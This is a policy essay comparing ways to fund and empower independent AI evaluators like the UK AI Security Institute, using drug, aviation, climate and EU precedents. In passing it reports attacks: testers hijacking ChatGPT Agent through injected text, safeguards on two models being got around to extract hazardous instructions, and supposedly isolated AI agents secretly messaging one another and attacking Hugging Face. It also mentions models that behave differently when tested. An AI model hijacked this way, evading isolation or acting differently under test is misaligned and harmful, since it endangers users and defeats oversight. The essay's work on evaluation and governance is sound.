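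The FDA disputed the findings and quickly produced its own figures, CTV News reported. These showed that withdrawals were slightly more common after last-minute approvals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, then in charge of drugs at the FDA, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them. There were so few withdrawals that a real effect could easily fail to reach significance, so the FDA's figures weaken the finding but do not refute it.

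Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later counted severe warnings and safety alerts as well as withdrawals, and again found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems after they went on sale. Both studies are observational, however. Reviewers may leave the hardest applications until last, and those drugs may be more likely to cause problems no matter when the FDA approves them.

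Even if the deadlines did cause harm, the fees may not have, because Congress could attach the same deadlines to tax money. The drug fees suggest that payers may ask for something other than a favourable verdict, and that legislators may grant it because it sounds reasonable. AI developers would probably ask for speed. Kalkar and colleagues report complaints that developers already give outside evaluators very little time. A levy law could keep deadlines out of the funding terms, or let the evaluator publish an "incomplete" finding when time runs out.

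Developers would also have more bargaining power than the companies that negotiate with the FDA. Those companies are numerous and their interests often differ, whereas five developers could easily agree on their demands. The developers would also need a deal less, since they can release a model without a regulator's approval.

### Vehicle makers and the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that studies air pollution, has taken industry money since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the worldwide motor vehicle industry each normally provide about half of its core budget. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies. A second committee, which plays no part in that work, reviews the results and publishes its own commentary on them, and neither committee answers to the sponsors.

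The arrangement faced a hard test in the late 1990s, after the EPA tightened its limits on fine particles in the air. The EPA had relied heavily on two large studies that linked the particles to early deaths, and industry critics demanded the underlying data. The institute, which vehicle makers helped to fund, arranged for an independent team to reanalyse both studies. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which supported regulation that would cost the vehicle makers money.

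The institute's record is evidence against the claim that any industry money corrupts the result. But a single case cannot show how often such an arrangement succeeds, and sponsors may still influence which subjects the institute studies. The split between the two committees probably helped, and so did the mix of funders, because the EPA and the vehicle makers want different things and each has a reason to object if the other gains too much influence.

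A similar institute for AI would suit research on shared methods, such as ways to detect models that behave differently when tested. Findings about car exhaust affect every manufacturer, so none has much more to lose than its rivals. But a report on a new AI model mainly affects its developer, which may provide a fifth or more of the budget. Public money might also do less to offset industry influence than it did at the institute, because a government that wants its own companies to win a technological race could side with them against the evaluators.

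### Ministers, shares and the next job

Refusing developers' money would leave other sources of bias. Gujarat's high court had turned to private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. Ministers and donors can steer a body through its budget. Bollinger and colleagues also warn that public institutes that take no money from industry could still be captured, because needing developers' goodwill can make them less willing to support tougher enforcement.

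Mixed funding may reduce bias if the funders have different interests. Otherwise, the body just has another funder to please. A fixed publication date for each report would help it resist pressure from both ministers and companies, since they would have to object openly instead of quietly asking for a delay.

Evaluators who own shares in a developer have a more personal conflict of interest. Many people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that employees usually cannot sell their shares until some time has passed. An evaluator who still owns $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 by writing a damaging report that lowered their value by 5%. Shares in a rival create the opposite temptation, because a damaging report on one developer may raise the value of another's shares.

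Federal officials in the United States generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances, and a private evaluator could adopt the same rule for its staff. The rule is easy to apply to an employee with shares in one of a thousand listed companies, but one with shares in a frontier AI developer has a stake in reports on nearly all such developers and might have little left to work on. Selling the shares before starting work is a cleaner solution, if the developer allows it. A blind trust is less useful, because the employee knows what went into it.

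The prospect of a future job may also influence evaluators. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated had, before moving, given those companies higher ratings than other agencies did. By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because tough work advertised their skill. Evaluators therefore have reason to be demanding if a prospective employer wants expertise, but not if it wants a favour.

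It is unclear which of these patterns would hold in AI. Koivula and Tlaie warn about evaluators who later join the companies they assessed, but give no figures. Moves from developers to evaluators are already common. AISI's early senior recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. The credit analysts are a worrying precedent because there are so few employers in AI that an evaluator who offends one developer may lose a large part of the job market. Evaluators embedded in a developer would also work every day beside people who could hire them.

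A long ban on working for any developer would make recruitment harder, especially if a body relies on short-term staff who expect to return to industry. A narrower rule would harm recruitment less. It could require evaluators to report job talks with a developer at once and stop work on its models. For a year after leaving, it could bar them only from joining developers whose models they had recently assessed. With five developers, this might still exclude a senior evaluator from most of them, so the body should probably pay part of their salary during that year.

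## The case for expert advice without legal powers

Even an unbiased finding improves safety only if somebody acts on it. On one view, the body that tests AI models should leave that action to others. It would only measure what a model can do, tell the developer and the government, and publish what it safely can. AISI and its American counterpart would then stay on the first step of the scale of powers.

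### The Tony Blair Institute's proposal

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) sets out a detailed British version of this view. The institute, the former prime minister's think tank, published it while the government was drafting an AI bill. According to press reports at the time, the bill would make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

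The paper proposed that the law make AISI an independent technical body with little political control over its work. AISI would improve testing methods, promote international standards and support outside assessors. It would not have to test every model itself, because companies would remain responsible for the safety of their products.

AISI would also monitor whether developers met their legal obligations and publish the results, but existing regulators would impose any penalties. Until Parliament had decided which regulator was responsible, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. The paper's model is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data. The guardian is legally independent of the health department and has no regulatory powers, which belong to the Information Commissioner's Office. The paper considers the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation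 less effective because it never became independent as planned, and warns against repeating this with AISI.

The proposal therefore denies legal powers to AISI but not to the rest of the state. The paper concedes that companies in other sectors have often ignored voluntary codes when nobody monitored and enforced them. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it. Developers have an obvious interest in being tested by a body that cannot fine them, but AISI would pass its evidence to others who could.

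### What ministers have said since

The bill did not appear. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) statutory powers. The technology minister Feryal Clark replied in writing that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, such as in a bank or a hospital. She did not mention powers for the institute. That October a member of the Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra's answer described the institute's research and again left regulation to the existing regulators.

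She defended the arrangement more directly in a January 2026 speech to the Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She said that close collaboration with developers had let AISI test more than 30 models, and called this "the best way to proceed". In a July debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer pointed out that AISI could not compel companies to engage with it. The minister answered that the government would legislate where it needed to.

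Ministers became more open to legislation in the autumn, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to a Commons committee chair in September that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions. In October he told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance on reporting near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said these plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

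A week later the government proposed an amendment to the bill that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen, leaving the details to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about the amendment's scope. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, claims that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower right to gather information after people lose oversight or control of an AI agent and an incident follows. Companies would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller adds that when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

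Neither commentator says that AISI has the power to delay a release. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed three amendments to give the institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

Ministers have so far followed only half of the Tony Blair Institute's proposal. AISI is not a regulator, but it has no legal independence either. When Burnham abolished its parent department in July 2026, peers used an urgent question to press the government about its plans and funding for AI and science, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed the abolished department as its parent.

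### Why the tester should not be the regulator

Researchers still disagree about how to test frontier models, so a rule based on today's methods can soon be out of date. The Tony Blair Institute gives the example of thresholds for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. In 2024 the EU used 10^25 training operations, an American executive order used 10^26, and a Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million. Training costs may fall, and a small model trained for a harmful purpose could stay below all three thresholds.

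AISI can change a test in days, whereas laws take years. But slow lawmaking can also be a reason to pass a short law early. A peer quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026) wanted a brief act requiring existing regulators to follow a set of principles. He did not want Parliament to still be discussing AI legislation in seven years' time, as he thought had happened with the Online Safety Act.

Unreliable tests are also a poor basis for automatic bans. Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 18 safe ones, so if every warning stopped a release, two thirds of the blocked models would be safe. If the warnings are only advice, somebody can look at other evidence before deciding whether to block a model.

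This is a good argument against writing technical details into an act or letting one test decide what happens to a model, but a weaker one against a right to demand documents, which does not depend on any particular test.

Supporters of advisory bodies also expect companies to speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute fears that developers would trust AISI less if it became a regulator. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister told the Lords in June 2026 that AISI had early access to models because developers respected it.

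American aviation offers some evidence that people report mistakes more readily to a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, started a scheme for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA has no power over pilots and removes their names from the reports. It has since received more than two million.

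But pilots also report because the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they told NASA about it within ten days. The scheme therefore needs a regulator that can impose penalties. AISI can promise not to punish a developer, but that promise gives the developer little reason to report if nobody else can punish it either.

Companies' trust may not be enough to secure access to their models. In autumn 2026 the White House barred Britain from the latest American models, then reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

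The last reason is democratic accountability. In the example above, testers can estimate that 18 of 27 warnings would be false, but they cannot determine from their expertise whether stopping 9 dangerous models justifies stopping 18 safe ones. One minister might accept that trade-off, and another might refuse because a safe model could speed up the search for new medicines. Voters can remove a minister who chooses badly, but not an engineer at AISI. Burnham said in November 2026 that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

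This argument assumes that ministers can carry out their decision. Britain has no law designed to let a minister delay a frontier model on AISI's advice, so in practice the decision usually belongs to the unelected developer.

### How advice reaches a decision

Advice can work without compulsion if the adviser and the recipient want the same thing. The best example is the agreements between CAISI, the American centre, and AI developers. CAISI signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later signed others, including with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A developer gives CAISI access to a model before or after release, CAISI's staff test the model and report what they find, and the developer decides what to change.

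In 2025 CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's other defences seemed to make the flaws harmless on their own, but the testers combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

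The case shows that a voluntary tester can find something that a leading developer missed. But the repair was quick, and OpenAI would have wanted it whoever found the flaws, so the case is little evidence of how a developer would respond to advice to postpone a major product for three months. Governments do not always use the centre's findings either. Its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision to block Mythos and Fable.

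The International AI Safety Report influences decisions less directly, because its readers are governments. About 100 experts review published research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers control the content and make no policy recommendations. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

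The report's interim edition concluded that general-purpose AI could increase cyber and biological risks. Four months later, the Tony Blair Institute cited this finding in its case for a law on frontier AI, while describing the current risks as low, but the government did not introduce the bill. The first full edition also had little visible effect on the Paris AI summit, held less than two weeks after its publication. The summit's declaration dealt only briefly with safety. Britain, which had paid for the report, refused to sign, partly because the declaration did not address national security enough.

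The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task. Its founding resolution provides for 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years, to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Each year they must present a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other groups. The panel can therefore warn governments that a risk is growing, but it has no mandate to tell them to ban anything. States that disagree about regulation can still support it, although the United States voted against the appointment of its members.

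The panel is too new for there to be a clear case of a government using or ignoring its findings. The IPCC, which works under almost the same restriction, has examples of both. In response to the IPCC's 2018 report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming, Britain asked its climate advisers to reconsider its emissions target, and in 2019 Parliament adopted the goal of net zero emissions by 2050. But at the UN climate talks two months after the report appeared, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not even agree to "welcome" it. The same advice led to a law in a country already inclined to act and had no comparable effect on governments that were not.

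A national institute can reach decision-makers more directly. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom so that the regulator can use its powers earlier, according to UK Parliament. AISI's directors also wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

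Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and had AISI publish it. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. How much of this the letter caused is unclear, since the government had already chosen AI as a priority for its G20 presidency in October. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but did not announce that he would compel them to accept it.

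### A warning that did not stop a release

Critics object that a developer can ignore advice without consequences. A peer gave the Lords an example in June 2026. He said that before Anthropic launched its Mythos and Fable models, AISI had found ways around their safeguards, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the technology anyway. He asked the government to give AISI the power to delay or prevent such launches.

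The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models, but did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses first. She said AISI had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to tell companies and regulators how to protect themselves, and that many basic precautions would make attacks with the new models less effective. According to Westminster Brief, she added later in the debate that AISI gives developers feedback and publishes its findings so that others can respond to them.

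Her reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, because a hospital that learns what a new model can do can update its software and restrict access to its network, even if the developer does nothing. But it does not address the peer's example. A hospital cannot stop a model from explaining how to make a poison, and publishing the method for getting past the safeguards would help people who want to make one. Only the developer can fix that weakness, whether by choice or because a government requires it.

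Sector regulators are in a similar position. They can tell a bank or a hospital not to use a model, but they cannot tell its developer to change it. When the Tony Blair Institute compared budgets in 2024, the government had allocated £10 million to prepare existing regulators for AI and £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade. Regulators can make only limited use of good advice if they cannot afford the staff to apply it.

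The Tony Blair Institute has a better reply, which is that AISI would publish a developer's failure to comply and a regulator or minister would impose the penalty. This could keep AISI separate from enforcement without leaving the developer free to ignore the finding. The institute doubts, however, that Britain could do much alone, because most frontier development happens abroad, fines have limited effects on large companies, and delaying a model only in Britain would do little for safety elsewhere. It still recommends including enforcement powers in the bill, to show developers that compliance matters and to prepare for stronger rules later.

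In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan argued that governments must create expert institutions as well as pass laws. He said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. But the act that created those inspectors also let them enter mills, question workers, make binding rules and sit as magistrates. AISI has more than 100 specialists but none of these powers.

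## The case for legal rights to information and to an official response

AISI's advice can be ineffective because a developer withholds evidence or because nobody with power responds to it. A middle position would address both problems by giving the institute a legal right to documents, answers and model access, and by requiring governments or developers to respond publicly to its findings. The institute would not become a regulator, since it would still have no power to make decisions about models.

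The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, works roughly this way. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. When it sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. By the board's own count, recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations. That rate is high for a body that cannot enforce them, though the board may avoid recommending what it expects recipients to refuse.

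A right to information would also make disclosure fairer for developers. Under voluntary testing, a company that shows more than its rivals runs a greater risk of an embarrassing report. That disadvantage is smaller if every developer has to answer the same questions. The law can also punish false or incomplete answers.

Access to information does not guarantee that anyone will recognise a problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers could already see the company's systems. An outside body with a right to the same logs might have asked about the traffic sooner, or might also have missed its significance.

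### How the European Union can obtain evidence

The EU's AI Act separates the experts who raise an alarm from the officials who act on it. The experts sit on a scientific panel of up to 60 members, whom the Commission chooses for their knowledge and their independence from AI companies. They can warn the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. They can also do so if they think a model belongs in the act's category of models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. An alert can lead to an evaluation in four steps:

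1. The panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that sets out the facts and gives a contact at the developer.
2. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, decides whether to investigate. It informs a board of representatives from the member states.
3. The Commission can demand the developer's technical documentation, including test results, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The demand sets a deadline. The AI Office may talk to the developer first.
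4. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, including members of the panel.

The Commission can also start an investigation without an alert. The panel cannot demand anything from a developer, so if it needs information for its own work, it has to ask the Commission, with reasons, to demand it.

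Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to provide documents or access, or that supplies misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million.

Suppose the larger developer could earn an extra €200 million by hiding a test result that would delay a release. The maximum fine would deter it only if it saw at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay. If hiding the result were worth €700 million, the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, so a developer that refuses to answer risks losing its European sales as well. A body with only an information power would need larger fines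 or daily penalties to deter developers as strongly.

No qualified alert or fine appears to have become public by the end of November 2026. Four months is a short time by EU standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission sent the social network X a request for information in October 2023, opened formal proceedings that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a fine over a request made in autumn 2026 would come near the end of 2028, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act.

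The European system gives strong rights to information but imposes a weaker duty to respond. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers, and the act's article on alerts does not require it to explain publicly why it has not acted. The panel could warn about the same model twice without the public learning how the Commission had responded.

### Who would hold the powers in Britain

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's security rules for essential services, such as energy and health, and for some of their suppliers. Peers used it to propose powers over AI, although ministers did not write it as an AI law. Mondaq links Lord Tarassenko's three amendments on AISI to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them carried out the attack.

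In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), an amendment by Tarassenko to clause 8 would make certain digital companies (mainly cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces) follow guidance from AISI as well as from the data protection regulator. The guidance would cover the security risks of AI products they rely on. This would give AISI some authority over businesses that use AI, but not the power to demand a model from a developer.

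Baroness Harding's amendments in the same list come closer to a power to obtain information. After a digital company had fully reported an incident, AISI or the data protection regulator could request a further report, due within 14 days at most. The company would also have to submit a final report on the cause and the remedy within a month of fully reporting the incident. However, only the regulator, not AISI, could specify what the further report had to contain.

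The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) refers to a more far-reaching proposal, a new clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for AISI. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so the prime minister's department would in effect hold these powers unless Parliament also separated AISI from it.

The government's amendments give powers directly to ministers. One set would let them order a provider of essential services to stop using or remove a supplier's product, presumably including an AI model, if they saw a risk to national security. The order would bind the provider, not the supplier, and ministers could forbid the provider to reveal it. Ministers would normally have to consult both companies first, but could skip this on national security grounds. Such a power can protect a hospital or a power station quickly, but it does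 little to inform the public.

The government added its clause on AI incidents in October. On a broad reading, the clause would let the government punish companies that refused an inspection or test. Smith expects that, on this reading, it would also cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model. On a narrow reading, the government could gather information only after a loss of oversight or control. Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had", since many businesses do not monitor their agents. On either reading, the power belongs to the government, not to an independent body.

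The dispute over the clause's scope may continue after the bill becomes law, because ministers will consult industry and then set the details in regulations. Before the government published the clause, ITPro quoted Nuala Polo as worrying that a reporting duty might fall only on the "victims", the operators of essential services, and not on AI companies. Developers hold much of the evidence about why an agent misbehaved, so if the duty covered only operators, they would often report incidents without knowing the cause.

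In February 2026 the Conservative technology spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that essential services report new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems, even if somebody had prevented the harm, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Such near misses can reveal the same faults as accidents, so an investigator who has to wait for an accident learns about the fault later than necessary.

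The bill was close to becoming law at the end of November 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

Ministers answer to Parliament and can see secret intelligence about an attack, which are good reasons to give them the power to investigate. But they also want AI companies to invest in Britain and give AISI early access to models, so they may be reluctant to start an investigation. Government departments also use AI and suffer attacks. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, which Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled, he told the department to commission an expert review of itself. An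 independent body with a right to the department's records could have started its own inquiry.

Mondaq reports that Lord Birt proposed a separate regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend extending the rules to new sectors. The government rejected a single regulator. A smaller change would let ministers impose penalties but give an independent AISI the right to start an investigation and decide what to ask.

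### The Climate Change Committee's right to an answer

Britain already has an expert body whose advice the government can reject but must respond to. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, which advises on the "carbon budgets" that limit the country's emissions over five-year periods. If ministers set a budget at a different level from the one the committee recommends, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October.

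These duties seem to have given the committee influence over targets. In 2011 some ministers argued in cabinet against the fourth carbon budget because of its cost, but the government set it at the level the committee recommended. Later governments followed the committee's advice on the fifth and sixth budgets, and on the net zero target of 2019. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan (2021) studied parliamentary debates and found that politicians treated the committee as a trusted source of information and used it to argue for more ambitious policy.

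The committee has had less success getting governments to carry out its advice. In 2024 it found that credible plans covered only a third of the emissions cuts needed for Britain's 2030 target. In 2023 it advised against expanding airports until the government had a national framework for managing their capacity. The Conservative government replied that it did not need to limit aviation directly, and in January 2025 its Labour successor backed a third runway at Heathrow. Both governments were free to reject the advice, but because they had a duty to respond, they had to reject it openly, which gave opponents a stated position to argue against.

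Britain met its first three carbon budgets, but this is weak evidence for the committee's influence because the financial crisis and the pandemic also reduced emissions. Binding targets also helped the committee. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the carbon budgets were unlawful. The judges were enforcing the government's duties under the act, not the committee's advice. AI risk has no similar target, so although a court could probably make a minister reply to AISI, it could not require the reply to contain an adequate plan.

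The climate timetable would also be too slow for tests of a new model. It gives the government up to 107 days to respond, from 30 June to 15 October. Under the American voluntary arrangement, testers can have a model for up to 30 days before its first release to outside partners. If they reported a danger on day 20 and the developer took 107 days to respond, the response would come 97 days after a release on day 30.

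An AI law could therefore set two deadlines. The government could have several months to answer an annual report on the whole industry, while a developer would have to answer a warning about a particular model within days. If the law also forbade release until the developer had answered, the tester could briefly delay the release. This power would be much weaker than a ban, because the developer could end the delay with any reply, even a refusal to change the model. It would still ensure that somebody at the company had read the warning before release.

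### What should count as an answer

A duty to respond achieves little if a company can satisfy it with a general statement of good intentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions for developers and a test for their answers. The questions concern who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. The paper says every answer should contain:

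- a named person who owns the decision
- the date on which the arrangement began or will begin
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has done so.

The paper proposes publishing any response that lacks one or more of the four elements as a non-answer. A developer that replied only that it had a strong safety culture and several layers of review would provide none of them. A developer could instead name its head of security and report that since 1 March she could halt any training run, that she had reviewed 40 decisions and changed three, and that nobody had yet tested halting a run. That would count as an answer, even though it revealed a serious weakness.

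The paper begins with voluntary publication, which one developer can do alone, and then adds contracts and, later, laws. It argues that developers would lose little by going first, because they would reveal how they make decisions, not what their models can do. But a developer with poor answers has the least reason to publish them, so voluntary publication might mostly produce information about the more careful companies. A legal duty would remove the option of staying silent. An independent body would then have to judge the answers, because a developer should not decide whether its own reply passes.

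Judging whether an answer is complete takes much less technical work than judging whether a model is safe. AISI could publish a table showing which developers had supplied each element, and an ordinary reader could check most of it. But a developer could name a person, give a date and a number, and demonstrate a working stop, and still fail to notice that its model was dangerous.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review it had defined beforehand. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. After two years, the company would have built six models and the team would have reviewed three. The paper calls unresolved work of this kind "review debt". It treats the comparison as a warning and does not claim that reviews must be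 faster than training. The length of a review does not determine its quality, so the body would also have to report which questions remained open.

The proposal also has a useful rule for secrets. A supervisor would read the full record of each important decision, and the public would see a summary. The developer could withhold sensitive content but could not hide that the record existed. For example, if AISI found a way to extract instructions for making a poison, it could announce that it had sent the developer a serious warning, and whether the developer had answered, without publishing the method.

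Later stages of the proposal would go beyond the middle position by adding a supervisor with authority to stop specified actions. Without that authority, the worst consequence for a developer that fails to answer might be publication of that failure, which may matter little to a company with eager customers.

### What a statute protects

Many supporters of these rights also want AISI to have its own act of Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), a petition with few signatures, argued that legal powers would protect the institute's "impartiality and longevity". British experience supports the claim about longevity better than the claim about impartiality.

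In 2010 a new British government decided to close two public bodies. The Sustainable Development Commission, which did not have its own act of Parliament, closed about eight months after ministers announced that they would stop funding it. The Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils, had its own act, so Parliament had to pass a law to abolish it. It closed more than four and a half years after the announcement. The comparison is imperfect, because the Audit Commission was larger and had more work to hand over. But an act gives a body's defenders time to object and requires the government to win a vote.

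An act can also fix what the body does. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave AISI its present name and announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, all without needing Parliament's approval. The Climate Change Committee has had more protection. It kept the duties Parliament had given it when Theresa May abolished the energy and climate department in 2016, and again when Rishi Sunak broke up that department's successor in 2023.

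A statute would not necessarily have stopped Burnham from moving AISI to the Cabinet Office. Ministers can change which department looks after a statutory body, and legal powers can follow such changes. UK Parliament lists a government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a minister who usually works in the Cabinet Office, use national security powers that the bill had given to the Secretary of State. To make AISI independent of whichever minister was responsible for it, Parliament would have to forbid ministers to direct its findings. The Climate Change Act lets ministers give the committee directions, but not about the content of its advice or reports.

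Ministers can still weaken a statutory body through appointments and money. After the Climate Change Committee's chair left in 2023, it had only an interim chair for about two years. Parliament can also repeal the act that created the body, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won power. The committee had support from both main parties for most of its existence, but the act could not guarantee that this would last.

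American law gives even less protection to the people who run a body. Under a 1914 law, the president may remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without accusing her of any of these. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the dismissal take effect while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case put in doubt a 1935 precedent that had upheld the protection.

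Under the reasoning of *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), a body that can only demand information has a better claim to independence than one that can fine developers or stop a release. In that case, the Supreme Court let the president remove the head of a consumer protection agency at will, partly because the agency could make rules and seek large penalties. But in May 2025 Trump also dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot fine anyone. The law protects the board's members from removal in the same words it uses for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

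An American AI body should therefore not depend on its leaders' job security. Congress could require it to publish on fixed dates and to send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time. The transport board already has to submit its budget requests in a similar way, so lawmakers can see the original figure even if the White House changes it. A president could still appoint a new head who wrote milder reports, but could not quietly suppress a report that Congress had already received.

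## The case for power to license or stop development

Even when an evaluator has a right to evidence and to an answer from the developer, the developer still decides whether to release a model, except in the EU, where the Commission can restrict or recall one. Leaving the decision to the developer works as long as it accepts the evaluator's findings. If it doesn't, the evaluator can publish its objections, but the developer can still start selling the model the same day.

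The American transport board usually persuades people to follow its recommendations, but it has waited decades for some of them. After two trains collided head-on in Connecticut in 1969, the board began to recommend automatic controls that could stop a train before a collision. Most railways did not install them. Congress made them compulsory in 2008, weeks after a driver in Los Angeles passed a red signal and 25 people died. The board had been right for almost 40 years and could not make anyone act. (The railways then took another 12 years to finish the work, so a legal order is not always quick either.)

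Drug regulation offers the opposite case. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. By law, it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was too thin. Each time the company resubmitted the application, she rejected it as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The company withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey had not known about the birth defects when she first refused. If she had only been able to advise, the company could have sold the drug while the two sides argued.

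A developer and an evaluator can have the same information and still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the developer $500 million and remove the risk of an accident that causes $100 billion in damage. After reading the same test results, the evaluator puts the chance of the accident at 1% and the developer puts it at 0.1%. The expected damage is $1 billion on the evaluator's estimate, which justifies the delay, but $100 million on the developer's, which does not. At present, the developer decides which estimate to act on, even though it would lose the $500 million by waiting.

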